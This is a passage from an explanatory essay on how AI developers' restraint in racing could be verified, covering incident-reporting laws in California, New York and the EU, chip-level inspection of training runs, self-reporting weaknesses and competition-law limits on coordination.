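Although Pachocki never proposed relying on perplexity alone, the objections still matter for tacit restraint because developers have to know which other measurements count. Suppose A and B both stay below 0.70, and A then triples its spending on reinforcement learning. A can say it has kept to the limit, while B may see the extra spending as a deviation and start to race. Tests of finished models would help settle such disputes, but their results come later than perplexity scores.

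### What the law requires

Reporting laws could require disclosure from developers that refuse to volunteer information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that covers the risks of using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

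California's law requires developers to report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, broadly follows it but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.

The Californian reports have two large gaps for rivals. The state exempts them from public-records requests and plans to publish only an anonymised annual summary of the incidents, so other developers don't see the evidence. The reports also cover danger rather than the pace of research, which tacit restraint depends on. A developer could truthfully report that a powerful internal model posed little catastrophic risk without saying that the model had doubled the developer's research speed.

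The European Union's AI Act requires some information much earlier. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing 10^25 operations in training, or of learning that it will. Because developers plan large training runs in advance, the notice could arrive before training ends. The Commission must also publish a list, which rivals can read, of the models it classes as posing systemic risk.

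But the Act mainly governs models that developers put on the European market. Its preamble exempts models used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. It is unclear whether this exemption would apply to a model that a company uses only to help build its next product. If it does, the Act would not cover the internal models that matter most to rivals.

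The thresholds create another gap. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken less than 10^26 operations each to train, and often far less, according to 机器之心. These include models that advanced the frontier. California counts later rounds of training towards its threshold, which McCandlish may not have done. Even so, some of the world's strongest models could fall outside a law meant for frontier models. The European threshold is ten times lower and would catch more of them.

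Governments could make these laws more useful to rivals without publishing confidential reports. A regulator that received quarterly figures on training, test scores and internal use could announce whether any developer's pace had changed sharply. California's three-month interval would be short enough to support restraint in many of the earlier examples, but the state would need authority to publish a conclusion and staff who could judge the figures.

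### Checking the chips

Inspectors could also check a developer's statements against its use of computing power. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips should occasionally save a record of the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) they hold. The developer would keep a log of each training run. Inspectors would read the records from a sample of chips, match them to the declared runs, and repeat small parts of the training to confirm that the logs were genuine. They would also track chip sales so that a developer could not use chips hidden from inspectors.

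Inspectors can sample fewer chips when a secret run is larger. If the run uses 5 per cent of a developer's chips, a random sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it uses half a per cent, inspectors need to sample about 600 for the same chance.

A modern training run may use only a small share of a developer's chips. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training might achieve 40 per cent of that, so a run of 10^26 operations would need about 2.9 million chip-days. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025. Anthropic could finish such a run in seven weeks with 5 per cent of them. The run would hardly show in satellite images or electricity use, but inspectors with access to the chips could find it.

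Such checks could show how much compute each training run used, when it started, and whether a developer that announced a pause had paused. They would give strong evidence of conduct if the tacit understanding concerned the size or timing of training runs, but they reveal much less about capability. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers perplexity to compute as a measure because efficiency gains seem to be a large part of the recent acceleration.

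The checks would also require physical access, chips that developers can't tamper with, and a reliable inventory of older chips that lack the necessary features. A company could voluntarily accept these requirements for its own data centres. Doing so would be harder in centres it rents, because the owner controls the equipment and other customers have confidential information to protect.

### Secrets, self-policing and competition law

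Every scheme gives outsiders something that could help a competitor or a spy. An evaluator's account is one more target for hackers, and an evaluator who moves between companies may carry ideas between them. Six extra people add little risk in a company whose own staff already know its methods. The more important problem is that details of how a developer sped up help outsiders judge it but also help competitors copy it, as Anthropic's redactions illustrate. A developer can avoid much of this conflict by publishing how much it sped up without explaining how.

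Better security prevents leaks that could alert rivals to a secret race. Evaluators could alert them instead, if they can report on how fast a company is developing AI.

Critics of the perplexity proposal object that developers would police themselves. The Rupture Brief stresses that each company would score itself on its own code, and finds no outside checks in OpenAI's essays. A company that chooses the test, runs it and reports the result can mislead rivals without breaking any rule. Kaplan's post calls for evaluators inside the companies, which would answer part of this objection. But a company that can redact the evaluators' evidence keeps some control over what rivals learn.

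Another suspicion is that leading developers would write limits that protect their own position. Whether a limit does this depends on its type. A cap on capability disadvantages the leader most, because it stops the leader first and lets followers catch up. The leader would fare much better under a cap on speed, which preserves whatever gap exists when it begins. Compulsory evaluators and inspections would also burden small developers more, unless the rules exempted them from the main duties, as California's law does.

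Competition law limits developers' ability to design such rules together. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. American law treats agreements much more strictly than tacit restraint, and good motives may not excuse an agreement. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a professional society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe engineering, because the Court would not accept the harm of competition itself as a defence.

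Whether sharing information is legal also depends on how firms do it. In 1921, the Court condemned hardwood producers who had sent each other detailed reports of their sales and prices. Four years later, it allowed flooring manufacturers to collect and publish averages that did not identify individual firms. The published loss curves fall between these cases, since they identify each company but anyone can read them. Private exchanges of unreleased scores and training plans would be closer to the hardwood case, though Awaya and Krishna's work suggests they might support restraint better.

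Restraint stops being tacit when developers exchange commitments. Restraint is still tacit if OpenAI publishes its scores and decides by itself not to go below 0.70, and Anthropic then makes a similar decision because it expects OpenAI to respond to its choice. If they negotiate the figure, or each promises to stop if the other does, they have an agreement. Kaplan describes a proposal that developers could carry out individually. In Pachocki's own wording, developers would set norms jointly and commit to common limits, which is closer to an agreement.

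An agreement would define what counts as racing, so developers would not have to guess. A government could do the same by setting the limit itself. Developers would then not need to promise each other anything, and the state would penalize a developer that raced in secret even if its rivals were too far behind to punish it.
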